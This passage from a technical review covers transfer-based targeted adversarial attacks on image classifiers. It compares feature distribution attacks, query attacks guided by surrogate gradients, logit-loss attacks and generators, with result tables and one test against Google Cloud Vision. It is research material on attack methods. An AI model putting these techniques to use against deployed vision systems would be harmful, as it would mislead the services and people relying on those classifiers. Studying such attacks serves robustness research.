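| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 10.1% / 21.0% | 6.1% / 13.4% |
| One layer and output loss | 46.9% / 68.1% | 30.6% / 50.6% |
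| Two layers and output loss | 58.6% / 78.8% | 38.0% / 62.5% |
| Three layers and output loss | 64.0% / 83.6% | 44.6% / 69.9% |
| Four layers and output loss | 65.8% / 85.3% | 48.1% / 73.0% |

FDA still beats the baseline with 20 times as many steps, so the short run in the main test can't fully explain its advantage. But the baseline still used cross-entropy, which has a vanishing gradient. Later researchers repeated the test with a simpler attack that avoids this problem.

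When images had to stay within 16/255 of a photograph, the four-layer attack with output loss succeeded 57.3% of the time on DenseNet-121 and 42.8% on VGG-16. Without that budget, the rates were only 8.5 and 5.3 points higher, though the two tests also differ in starting image and number of steps. A third of the unrestricted images still failed on DenseNet-121, which suggests that the differences between the networks limit transfer more than the pixel budget does.

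### A starting direction for query attacks

Some attackers can send trial images to the victim and see its class probabilities. They can estimate the victim's gradient by changing the image slightly in a random direction and measuring how much the loss changes. An ImageNet image has up to about 270,000 color values, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, and a query attack can need tens of thousands of trials per image.

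Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, used a surrogate to choose better directions. Their method, P-RGF, draws each direction u as a mixture:

u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r

Here v is the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length 1, and r is a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to it. With F for the victim's loss and σ for a small step, each query contributes this estimate:

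g = [F(x + σu) − F(x)] / σ · u

The attack averages these estimates over q directions. In P-RGF, λ controls how much to trust the surrogate and is separate from the layer weights in FDA. The best value depends on α, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's. Cheng and colleagues proved that the attacker should use the surrogate's gradient alone (λ = 1) whenever, for an image with D color values:

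α² ≥ (2q − 1) / (D + 2q − 2)

With 50 directions and 270,000 color values, the right-hand side is about 0.00037, so a cosine of 0.02 is enough. The surrogate's gradient is then a better guide than 50 random trials, even though it is about 89 degrees from the victim's, or nearly perpendicular. The attacker doesn't know α in advance but can estimate it with a few extra queries.

Inkawhich and colleagues used five-layer FDA with output loss to supply v and compared it with the momentum method. The attacks ran for ten steps on the surrogate alone, then five more with P-RGF. The table gives targeted success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

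| Queries per image | DenseNet-121, momentum method | DenseNet-121, FDA | MobileNetV2, momentum method | MobileNetV2, FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 57.9% | 0.1% | 22.9% |
| 100 | 5.5% | 70.5% | 2.1% | 35.5% |
| 500 | 7.5% | 81.2% | 4.2% | 56.8% |
| 1,000 | 10.2% | 87.3% | 6.9% | 71.9% |
| 2,000 | 14.9% | 92.9% | 12.3% | 85.5% |

With 2,000 queries, the FDA version reached an average success rate of about 93% across all six pairs tested. The queries helped most on MobileNetV2, the hardest victim, where they raised success by almost 63 points and overcame much of the resistance it had shown to pure transfer.

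The first row comes from the ten-step transfer attack and the others from 15 steps, so some of the gain at 100 queries may be due to the extra steps. The rise from 100 to 2,000 queries is not affected, because those rows all use 15 steps. FDA may work so much better than the momentum method here because its direction is closer to the victim's gradient, or simply because its first ten steps leave the image nearer the target class. Starting both attacks from the same image and changing only v would distinguish these explanations.

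Researchers have kept using surrogates to save queries, including against victims that return only a label. In that setting, *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) found that using several surrogates can help more than using one. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) combined existing query attacks with a pixel change computed on CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, which cut the number of queries by nearly 80%.

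## When the two networks were trained on different data or classes

In all the ImageNet tests so far, the victim and surrogate were trained on the same images and had the same classes. Real attackers rarely have this advantage, because companies seldom publish their training data. Inkawhich and colleagues first attacked networks trained on different images from the surrogate's, and later networks that shared no classes with it. FDA still succeeded more than half the time for some target classes, but almost never for others.

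### Why shared training data flatters the results

Two networks trained on the same photographs can learn the same coincidental patterns. If most of the geese stand near water, both networks may treat water as a sign of a goose, and an attack that adds a watery texture will then work on both. The attack might fail on a victim network trained on photographs of geese in fields. Shared labels also help the attack transfer, because "goose" covers the same birds in both networks.

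In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) list 18 earlier attacks, nearly all tested on surrogates and victims that shared training data and labels. To measure the effect of this overlap, they collected about two million images from the web, trained surrogates on some of them and ran untargeted attacks on standard ImageNet networks. Four surrogates with 24 classes each lowered the victims' accuracy by 58%, compared with 72% for the same four architectures trained on ImageNet. With a different set of three architectures, the gap was only 4 points. The ImageNet surrogates also had far more classes, so the shared images may not explain the whole difference.

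The effect was uneven in other experiments. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, trained networks for the same two-class tasks, such as cats versus dogs, on pictures from either Bing or Google. Attacks were less successful when the pictures came from different sources, but a mismatch in architecture reduced success more. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, varied the proportions of shared images and shared classes separately. On CIFAR-100, untargeted success rose with the share of common images (a correlation of 0.81) but fell slightly with the share of common classes (−0.31). On CIFAR-10, both signs were reversed. Results also varied more between runs when the networks had few classes in common. These attacks used a pixel budget almost five times the usual one, and an untargeted attack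 doesn't need the two networks to represent a target class in similar ways.

### Three tests with parts of ImageNet

For targeted attacks, Inkawhich and colleagues built smaller datasets by grouping ImageNet classes. Sets A and B have 15 broad classes each. Ten of these have the same names in both sets but contain different ImageNet classes. In set A, "bird" means brambling, junco, bulbul, jay and magpie, while in set B it means house finch, indigo bunting, robin, chickadee and water ouzel. The other five classes in each set are unique to it, such as turtle in A and crab in B. Set C has 20 broad classes.

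A and B share no photographs, and networks trained on them learn somewhat different concepts. A ResNet-50 trained on A correctly labels 95% of new photographs of the ten shared classes when they come from A, but only 81% when they come from B. The sets are still more alike than two independent collections would be, because all the photographs come from ImageNet and went through the same labeling process.

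The table gives targeted success rates, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim. In the first row, both networks were trained on the same images.

| Surrogate's data | Victim's data | Momentum method | FDA, one layer | FDA, five layers | FDA, five layers and output loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set B | Set B | 21.4% | 60.8% | 75.4% | 78.5% |
| Set A | Set B | 11.7% | 45.8% | 61.9% | 63.1% |
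| All of ImageNet | Set B | 3.3% | 21.0% | 45.5% | 36.3% |
| Set A | All of ImageNet | 0.9% | 6.9% | 12.2% | 12.6% |
| Set C | All of ImageNet | 2.7% | 14.1% | 22.4% | 23.9% |

Without shared images, the full attack's success on the set B victim fell from 78.5% to 63.1%, a loss of about a fifth. The momentum method's success fell by almost half, although it caused slightly more errors than before. In the opposite direction, from B to A, the full attack's success fell further, from 77.8% to 56.2%. These rates are higher than those for full ImageNet partly because the victim has only 15 labels, so a random error has a 1 in 14 chance of hitting the target class, compared with 1 in 999 for full ImageNet.

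The result partly addresses the NeurIPS reviewer's objection that FDA uses the victim's training images. The auxiliary classifiers learned only from set A, and the attack still reached the target class more than five times as often as the momentum method. However, FDA had labeled images that the momentum method could not use.

### Deeper layers for broader classes

For the 15-class surrogates, the layer search started at block 1 of group 4, deeper than it did for ImageNet. It then added block 6 of group 3, block 2 of group 4, and blocks 5 and 4 of group 3.

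Together these are five consecutive blocks late in the network. None are in group 2, which contained two of the five chosen for ImageNet. However, the stand-in victim was a DenseNet-121 trained on set A, the same images as the surrogate, so the search may have missed layers that would transfer better to set B.

### When output loss hurts

Adding output loss made the attack less successful when a 1,000-class surrogate attacked a 15-class victim, though it helped in every other test. To make this victim predict "bird", the attacker picks one of the five classes that make up "bird", such as house finch, and uses it as the target on the surrogate. With five layers, output loss reduced success from 45.5% to 36.3% on the set B victim and from 45.5% to 37.5% on the set A victim. It also reduced success with one, two, three or four layers.

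The surrogate, layers and weights were the same as in the full ImageNet test, where output loss had helped. The main difference was what the victim had learned. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the two networks' decision boundaries differed so much that the surrogate's were no longer relevant.

The gradient of cross-entropy shows how this could happen. With respect to the logit z of class c, it is:

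∂H/∂z_c = p_c − 1 for the target class, and p_c for every other class

Suppose the surrogate gives house finch a probability of 0.5, robin 0.4 and beagle 0.1. Minimizing H then lowers the robin logit four times as strongly as the beagle logit. Much of the change to the image therefore makes it look less like a robin, even though this victim would classify a robin as a bird, the label the attacker wants. The middle-layer classifiers also learned to separate house finches from robins, but only about one in a thousand of their negative examples were robins.

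Replacing the output loss with −log of the combined probability of all the component bird classes would test this explanation. If competition between similar birds causes the harm, this change should remove most of it. A smaller weight on the output loss might also help, since Inkawhich and colleagues did not adjust the weight for this test.

### When the victim knows more classes

Attacks from the 15-class surrogate on a 1,000-class victim reached the target class only 12.6% of the time at best. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to the surrogate learning less detailed features for its simpler task. The scoring was also strict, since an attack targeting "dog" succeeded only if the victim predicted one of the five breeds in the surrogate's dog class, although ImageNet has more than a hundred.

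With the 20-class surrogate, an attack using four layers and the output loss nearly doubled the best rate, to 24.3%. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger training set. But the classes in set C are also more uniform, which may make them easier to imitate regardless of how many there are. The dogs in set C are five kinds of retriever, while those in set A include a basset hound and a Staffordshire bull terrier.

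Jalwana and colleagues found some independent support for the effect of size. In their untargeted attacks with three surrogates, the victims' accuracy fell by 34% when the surrogates had two classes, 40% with 14 and 54% with 24. However, one group of four surrogates did slightly better with 14 classes than with 24.

### Choosing a proxy for a class the surrogate lacks

In the tests above, the surrogate was always trained on some version of the target class. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, asked whether an attack could work when it wasn't. They grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broad classes and trained the surrogates on 15 and the victims on the other 15, so the two sides shared neither images nor labels.

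If the target class is "snake" and the surrogate has never learned snakes, the attacker needs a proxy class, one that the surrogate knows and the victim tends to mistake for a snake. The attack has four steps:

1. Send ordinary photographs of every surrogate class to the victim and record its predicted labels.
2. Arrange the results in a class correspondence matrix, in which each entry is the share of photographs from one surrogate class that received one victim label.
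3. Choose a surrogate class with a high entry for the target label and train auxiliary classifiers for it.
4. Change the source image so that the surrogate's features resemble the proxy class, then submit it to the victim.

As a hypothetical example, if the victim labels 60 of 100 lizard photographs as snakes, the lizard–snake entry is 0.60. The victim has no "lizard" label, so it has to give lizards a different one. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that it often labels them as snakes because the two animals have similar scales.

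The attack used a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 together as surrogates, with four inner layers from each and no output loss. This required eight auxiliary classifiers for "lizard", one per layer. The attack started from photographs of the victim's other 14 classes, such as monkeys and crabs, and raised the lizard probability at all eight layers over ten steps, within the usual 16/255 budget. Six victim architectures labeled an average of 56.5% of the images "snake". The momentum method, with the same surrogates and proxy, reached 12.3%.

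The victims misclassified 69.8% of FDA's images and labeled about four-fifths of those as snakes, the intended result. They misclassified 31.6% of the momentum method's images and labeled about two-fifths of those as snakes. FDA's success rate varied by architecture, from 47.7% on VGG-19 to 70.6% on DenseNet-169.

### Why a strong correspondence is not enough

Inkawhich and colleagues attacked the eleven pairs with the strongest correspondences on a VGG-19 victim. The results, averaged over all six victims, differ enormously.

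| Target class on the victim | Proxy class on the surrogates | Momentum method | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier or retriever | Spaniel | 13.8% | 69.2% |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Big cat | House cat | 11.3% | 54.1% |
| Beetle | Insect | 8.1% | 32.0% |
| Crab | Turtle | 6.6% | 25.1% |
| Crab | Fish | 5.8% | 25.0% |
| Monkey | Mustelids (weasels, otters and similar) | 4.5% | 13.7% |
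| Clothing | Musical instrument | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| Beetle | Spider | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |

Boats were a very poor proxy. The victims misclassified 59.9% of the images in that attack. If those errors had been spread evenly over the 14 wrong classes, about 4.3% of the images would have been classified as "large vehicle", but only 2.1% were. The attack changed the images enough to cause errors, but not the ones expected from the matrix.

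This may be because the matrix and the attack depend on different features. The matrix records how the victim labels a whole boat photograph, including the boat's overall shape and the background. The auxiliary classifier learns what separates boats from the surrogate's other classes, which include small vehicles. Features that boats share with cars and trucks help little with this, so the attack may leave out the features that led the victim to label a boat as a large vehicle. The victim may also have assigned that label only because its other classes fitted even less well.

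Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that a strong correspondence is necessary for reliable success but not sufficient. It makes sense that it would be necessary, because if the victim doesn't classify real birds as big game, there is little reason to expect it to classify an altered image with bird-like features that way. But the researchers did not test this, because they attacked only pairs with strong correspondences.

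The class of the starting image matters too. With lizards as the proxy for snakes, the attack got 84% of monkey photographs classified as snakes, but only 32% of clothing photographs. With insects as the proxy for beetles, success ranged from 51% for terriers to 16% for fungi. No starting class was best for every pair. Attackers can therefore do much better than the average success rate if they can choose the starting image, but may do much worse if they have to disguise a particular object.

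### A harder split

In the first split, the surrogates and the victims both had some kind of dog, cat and vehicle. The second split gave all four dog classes to the surrogates and all the cats and road vehicles to the victims. FDA's average over the tested pairs fell from 33% to 21%.

Attacks succeeded most often with trains as the proxy for large vehicles (44.8%) and insects as the proxy for spiders (44.4%). A spaniel worked as a proxy for a house cat 22.5% of the time, and a retriever for big game such as bison 18.4% of the time. Four of the ten pairs were below 10%, and in one of these, with instruments as the proxy for clothing, the momentum method did slightly better than FDA (8.5% versus 8.2%). The harder split therefore mostly limited which classes an attacker could target.

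The ResNet-50 surrogates in both splits used the same four consecutive blocks, from block 5 of group 3 to block 2 of group 4. This agrees with the earlier search on set A, so the preference for late layers in networks with broad classes does not seem to come from one particular choice of classes.

### From ImageNet objects to Places365 scenes

The last test in the 2021 study used victims trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs labeled with 365 kinds of scene, such as campsites and churches. The surrogates were three networks trained on ImageNet, whose classes are mostly objects. About ten classes overlap between the datasets. Inkawhich and colleagues selected 20 promising pairs, eight of them with overlapping classes, and attacked 5,000 photographs for each pair and victim.

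| Target scene | ImageNet proxy | Overlapping classes? | Momentum method | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop | Shoe shop | Yes | 3.5% | 80.8% |
| Fountain | Fountain | Yes | 8.9% | 71.4% |
| Barn | Barn | Yes | 2.0% | 20.9% |
| Campsite | Mountain tent | No | 2.0% | 59.5% |
| Bedchamber | Four-poster bed | No | 10.2% | 55.3% |
| Lighthouse | Beacon | No | 0.5% | 12.7% |
| Hot spring | Geyser | No | 0.1% | 6.6% |

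FDA averaged 44% on the eight overlapping pairs and 26% on the other twelve, compared with 3% and 2% for the momentum method. The overlap therefore inflates the overall result but can't account for most of it. A shared name also did not guarantee success, as the barn results show. The division between the groups is imprecise, since a beacon and a lighthouse are nearly the same thing.

These averages cover 20 chosen targets out of 365. An attacker who needs a particular scene may find no good proxy for it. The standard test is less restrictive because any of its 1,000 classes can be the target.

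Building the matrix also takes queries. Inkawhich and colleagues describe the number as small, but for Places365 they used all 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set. The attacker sends ordinary pictures, needs only the predicted labels, and does this once, before any attack. In the 15-class tests, the matrices looked much the same for different victim architectures, so an attacker could reuse one. Most strong matches were also intuitive enough to guess, though guessing would not show which of them lead to successful attacks. Also sending up to 1,000 queries per image during the attack raised the lizard–snake success rate to 86%.

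### One picture of the target class instead of a proxy

A later method replaces the proxy class and its queries with a single photograph of the target class. Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, train a generator, a network that takes a source image and a target image and produces the pixel change directly. During training, it learns to make the altered source image match the target image's features in a middle layer of the surrogate. The main loss is:

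L = 1 − cos(f_L(attacked image), f_L(target image))

This method resembles the Activation Attack, but the generator is trained on many pairs of images from 200 ImageNet classes instead of starting from scratch each time. It also tracks where features are in the target image, which makes a position-by-position comparison of the two feature maps more meaningful. Because the loss uses no class labels, the attacker can later supply an image from a class the generator was not trained on.

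Gonçalves and colleagues criticize earlier "cross-domain" targeted attacks for computing their losses on surrogates trained on the victim's dataset. They trained their surrogates and generators only on ImageNet. The table shows results with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and the usual pixel budget. The third column gives the approximate rate for an attack whose results are unrelated to the chosen target.

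| Victim's dataset | Classes | Expected by chance | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (CUB-200-2011) | 200 | 0.5% | 11–13% |
| Aircraft models | 100 | 1% | 13–20% |
| Car models | 196 | 0.5% | 12–19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% | 9.0% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 10% | 6.7% |
| House-number digits (SVHN) | 10 | 10% | 15.7% |

The results for birds, aircraft and cars are far above chance, which is impressive for an attack that makes no queries and uses one picture of the target. The CIFAR-10 and STL-10 results show no sign that the attack can steer the victim toward a chosen class. Even the better results are well below the 44% that the attack achieved with the same surrogate against an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, on 800 classes that the generator had not been trained on. Gonçalves and colleagues did not test the proxy method, so it is unclear which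 method would do better on the same victims.

They also trained generators on different blocks of a ResNet-50 surrogate. The 14×14 feature maps worked best for ImageNet, birds, aircraft and cars. On ImageNet, the logits and the 7×7 maps did worse, which they attribute to deep layers being biased toward the surrogate's own dataset and classes. The harm from output loss in the 2020 test is consistent with this explanation.

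A single image from a different dataset can represent a target class poorly. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) includes an experiment on models that match images with text, in which the attacker targets ImageNet classes using only example images from Caltech-256. The mismatch usually lowered the attack's success, but by much less when the attack averaged over several examples instead of relying on one.

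## Retests against simpler and generative attacks

The 2020 experiments compared FDA with output-loss attacks that ran for only ten steps and gave the surrogate the same version of the image each time. Two groups soon reported better results than FDA's. One trained networks to generate the pixel changes for a given target class. The other kept the ordinary output attack but ran it for longer, with a different loss and random changes to the image at each step. Their comparisons don't show how FDA would perform under the same conditions.

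### Three objections and a generator

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, made three objections to FDA:

- It needs a labeled dataset to train the auxiliary classifiers.
- The attacker has to search for the best layer or combination of layers.
- It transfers badly from surrogates with poor features, such as VGG networks.

The first two increase the computation the attack needs, and they compound because each layer in the search needs its own classifiers before the attacker can test it.

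The generative alternative trains a separate network for each target class. The network takes any photograph and produces the pixel changes in one pass. It learns to make the surrogate's outputs for altered photographs match those for real photographs of the target class.

The generator only partly avoids the need for labels. Its surrogate can be trained on unlabeled images, but someone still has to pick out example photographs of the target class (1,300 in these experiments).

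The table gives targeted success rates for the ten classes from the first FDA paper, with a budget of 16/255.

| Surrogate | Victim | FDA, one layer | FDA, several layers | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 21.0% | 48.3% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | 16.0% | 32.1% | 79.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 34.0% | 48.3% | 69.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | 34.0% | 42.0% | 61.8% |
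| VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | 2.1% | 5.4% | 47.1% |
| VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | 3.0% | 6.0% | 48.3% |

The one-layer figures agree well with those in the first FDA paper, which reported averages of 34%, 18% and 2.3% for the three surrogates. The figures for several layers are harder to trace. The table gives 48.3% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, but Inkawhich and colleagues had reported 38.6% with five layers and 57.9% when the output loss was added. The table doesn't show how many layers the attack used or whether it included the output loss. These missing details probably don't change which attack comes first, since the generator's 84.4% is also well above 57.9%.

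The VGG-19 rows complicate the third objection. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the generator succeeds on almost half the images, while FDA succeeds on about 5%. VGG-19 must therefore share a good deal of information about the target class with other networks, and FDA fails to use it.

The generator also works at the output layer, the least promising layer under the 2020 explanation. With an ordinary ImageNet surrogate, it matches the surrogate's 1,000 class scores. If features near the output were simply too specific to the surrogate, an attack based on those scores shouldn't transfer this well. Training on 50,000 photographs may keep the generator from relying on the surrogate's peculiarities. If so, how an attack uses a layer can matter as much as the layer's depth.

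### Running the simple attack for longer

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2021), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argued that output-loss attacks had looked weak because researchers stopped them too early. Most targeted attacks ran for 20 steps or fewer, like untargeted attacks, which converge quickly. Targeted attacks keep improving for much longer, and a real attacker has no reason to stop after 20 steps.

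The test used 1,000 photographs released with the 2017 contest, each with an assigned target class. The budget was again 16/255 and the step size 2/255. Every attack used momentum, random resizing and padding, and gradient smoothing. Resizing and padding give the surrogate a slightly different version of the image at each step. Smoothing blurs the gradient, which approximates averaging gradients over many shifted copies of the image.

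The attacks differed only in their loss. The logit attack drops the softmax and maximizes the surrogate's raw score for the target class.

| Surrogate and victim | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
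| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | Logit | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 13.1% | 17.3% | 19.4% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | Logit | 17.2% | 39.7% | 43.7% |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 7.7% | 10.8% | 10.9% |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | Logit | 13.5% | 35.3% | 38.7% |

The longer run and the logit loss work best together. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, switching from cross-entropy to the logit loss at 20 steps gains 2.4 percentage points, so comparing the two only in short runs would have given researchers little reason to prefer either. Running cross-entropy for 300 steps gains 15.7 points, and making both changes gains 45.6.

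Augmentation seems to account for another large part of the improvement. Cross-entropy reaches 26.9% after 20 steps here, while the momentum method reached 3.0% after ten in the FDA experiments. The images and the number of steps differ, but when Zhao and colleagues tested the three methods separately, only random resizing helped much. They suggest that it makes the gradient toward the target class more generic because the surrogate never receives quite the same image twice. Naseer and colleagues also found that random resizing helped, raising the momentum method from 3.4% to 15.5% in their tests from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

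Short runs can even rank attacks in the wrong order. Zhao and colleagues also tested Po+Trip, an earlier loss that makes the gradient grow as the attack proceeds. With several surrogates and victims of similar design, it beat cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8% to 51.6%) but trailed it after 100 (84.4% to 87.7%). The ten-step comparisons in the FDA papers could be misleading in the same way.

The simple attack had a success rate of only 11.2% on ResNet-50 and 13.2% on DenseNet-121 after 300 steps with VGG-16 as the surrogate, so the third objection to FDA applies to it too. Its success also depends on how plausible the target class is for the original photograph. In a test with several surrogates, its success rate fell from 83.8% when the target was the class with the second-highest score to 52.8% when it was the class with the lowest. The success rate with cross-entropy fell much further,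 from 89.9% to 25.1%, so a test using only easy targets would have made cross-entropy look like the better loss.

Zhao and colleagues also used four surrogates together to alter 100 images, which they sent to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service with its own labels. The target class, or one with a similar meaning, appeared among the service's confident labels for 18% of images from the logit attack and 7% from cross-entropy. The true class was missing from those labels for 51% of images in both cases, so changing the loss made the attack better at producing the target label but didn't cause more errors.

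### Why cross-entropy stalls

The different effect of extra steps comes from the gradients of the two losses. With z_t for the target logit and p_t for its softmax probability, cross-entropy is:

J = −log p_t = −z_t + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Differentiating the first term with respect to z_t gives −1. The second gives exp(z_t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is p_t again. So:

∂J/∂z_t = −1 + p_t = −(1 − p_t)

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the target logit z_t has size 0.1 when the target probability is 0.9, and 0.001 when it is 0.999. The logit attack's loss is −z_t, whose derivative is always −1, so its upward push on the target logit does not weaken as the surrogate becomes more confident.

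This doesn't quite explain the results, because the momentum method divides each gradient by its size, so a gradient of 0.001 should work as well as a gradient of 1. Some versions skip the division. The algorithm that Zeng and colleagues give for their own attack adds the raw gradient to the running total, so once the gradients shrink, they can hardly change the total's direction.

Even with the division, the two losses push the image in different directions. Written for the pixels, the cross-entropy gradient is:

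∇J = −(1 − p_t) · [∇z_t − Σ wⱼ ∇zⱼ], where wⱼ = pⱼ / (1 − p_t)

The sum runs over all classes except the target, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. Dividing by the gradient's size removes the factor in front but leaves the subtraction inside the brackets. Suppose the surrogate gives the target, goose, a probability of 0.999, black swan 0.0009 and bulldog 0.0001. The weights are then 0.9 for black swan and 0.1 for bulldog. Adding a long neck might raise the goose and swan logits equally. Cross-entropy would then count only a tenth of the change's effect on the goose logit, while the logit attack would count all of it. Another network may rely on the long neck to recognize a goose, so cross-entropy can neglect useful features because a similar class shares them.

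Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) observed the stall directly in *Logit Margin Matters* by tracking the logits of 50 images during attacks on ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the target logit and its lead over the other classes rose quickly at first, but then the lead stopped growing and the highest logits all fell together. Cross-entropy allows this because it depends only on the differences between logits. Under the logit attack, the target logit and its lead both kept rising, although the logits of other classes also rose considerably.

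If saturation is the problem, reducing it should improve cross-entropy attacks. Weng and colleagues tried dividing all the logits by a constant before the softmax. With one competing class and a lead of 10, the factor 1 − p_t is about 0.00005. Dividing the logits by 5 reduces the lead to 2 and raises the factor to 0.12, so the gradient remains large enough to drive the attack. They also tried dividing by the current gap between the two highest logits, which avoids choosing a constant.

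Zeng and colleagues later tested 200-step attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. Ordinary cross-entropy succeeded 44.9% of the time, the recalibrated version 70.8% and the logit attack 70.0%. Stopping cross-entropy from saturating closed the whole gap, so the raw logit has no special advantage for this pair of networks.

### The direct comparison on noise images

Zhao and colleagues compared their attacks with FDA only on images built from random noise without a pixel budget. They explain in a footnote that Inkawhich and colleagues had not released their code. All attacks used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ran for the same number of steps. Each result is an average over 4,000 images with random target classes.

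| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, four layers and output loss | 65.8% | 48.1% |
| Cross-entropy | 69.3% | 54.1% |
| Po+Trip | 88.1% | 67.8% |
| Logit | 84.1% | 74.2% |

All three simple attacks outperform FDA, and none needs auxiliary classifiers or extra images. However, the FDA figures are identical to those in the 2020 paper, whose attacks used no augmentation. Zhao and colleagues left momentum out of their own attacks for this comparison, but they don't mention removing random resizing or gradient smoothing.

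The cross-entropy results show how much such differences matter. In the original experiment, Inkawhich and colleagues' 200-step cross-entropy attack reached 10.1% on DenseNet-121 and 6.1% on VGG-16. Zhao and colleagues' version reached 69.3% and 54.1% with the same loss and surrogate. The loss and the number of steps can't explain the rise of almost 60 points on DenseNet-121, so augmentation is the most likely cause.

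FDA beat cross-entropy by a wide margin when neither attack used augmentation, and lost narrowly when only cross-entropy used it. The logit attack had a larger lead over FDA, 18 points on DenseNet-121, but part of that lead may also come from augmentation. The comparison shows that an attacker can get better results than FDA's published ones without training anything, but not that FDA's inner-layer objective is worse than an output objective.

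### Results within a pixel budget

Attacks that start from a photograph and stay within a budget matter more in practice. The table compares the two sets of results for these attacks, which come from separate papers. FDA uses five layers and the output loss.

| Surrogate | Victim | FDA, 10 steps | Logit attack, 20 steps | Logit attack, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 57.9% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
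| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 43.5% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 50.1% | 17.2% | 43.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 48.0% | 13.5% | 38.7% |

These are not results of a single experiment. The budget and step size were the same, but almost everything else differed:

- FDA's figures come from 15,000 ImageNet validation photographs that both networks had classified correctly, with five random targets each. The logit attack's come from 1,000 contest photographs with one assigned target each.
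- FDA ran for ten steps, and the logit attack for up to 300.
- Only the logit attack used random resizing and gradient smoothing.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the long logit attack beats FDA by 15 to 19 points. With DenseNet-121, FDA leads by 6 to 9 points despite using a thirtieth of the steps and no augmentation. In short runs, FDA leads on all four pairs by at least 19.5 points.

The logit attack depends far more on the surrogate than FDA does. Its success is 29 points lower when DenseNet-121 is the surrogate and ResNet-50 the target than when the roles are reversed, while FDA's is only 8 points lower. In the FDA experiments, a single inner layer worked about equally well in both networks (19.4% and 20.4%). DenseNet-121's inner layers may therefore be as useful to an attacker as ResNet-50's, even though its output is less useful. If this is right, inner layers should help most on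 surrogates whose output transfers badly. VGG-19 is a counterexample, since attacks using either its output or its inner layers transferred poorly.

The logit attack and multi-layer FDA can be compared indirectly, since each has been compared with the generator. Zhao and colleagues tested the generator and the logit attack on the same ten target classes, using photographs from all classes. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the generator reached 79.6% and the logit attack 75.9%. In Naseer and colleagues' table, the generator scored 36 points higher than multi-layer FDA for the same pair. These results suggest that the logit attack beats FDA from ResNet-50, but the comparison relies on the FDA figure of uncertain origin.

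When the budget was halved to 8/255, the logit attack outperformed the generator, 44.5% to 37.5%. The generator's changes rely on visible patterns from the target class, and Zhao and colleagues suspected that a tight budget would weaken these patterns more. Both FDA papers ran their targeted ImageNet attacks only at 16/255, so it is unclear how well FDA works with smaller changes.

### What each attack costs

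The logit attack needs no preparation. Zhao and colleagues ran it for 300 steps on 20 images at a time, which took about three seconds per image on a 12-gigabyte graphics card. Most of FDA's computation happens beforehand, because a five-layer attack needs five trained classifiers for every target class.

This preparation saves computation overall only if enough images are attacked afterwards. Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the surrogate, so the logit attack's 300 steps take 600 passes per image. Training five classifiers takes 512,000 forward passes if they share the same images and about 2.6 million if they don't. Ignoring the classifiers' own computation, that is roughly equivalent to running the logit attack on 850 to 4,300 images, which would take 40 minutes to three and a half hours on the same card. After that, a ten-step FDA attack takes about a thirtieth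 as much computation per image as the logit attack.

FDA could therefore take less compute than the logit attack for an attacker who wants many thousands of images misclassified as one class, but it takes much more for an attacker who wants a different class each time. Preparing all 1,000 classes without sharing work between them would take one to five months on that card, although the classifiers can train in parallel. The logit attack would need no preparation and no labeled images.

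Generators have the same problem, because each one trains for 20 passes over 50,000 photographs and handles only one target class. Zeng and colleagues calculated that a full test with four surrogates would need 4,000 generators, so they used ten that Naseer and colleagues had released.

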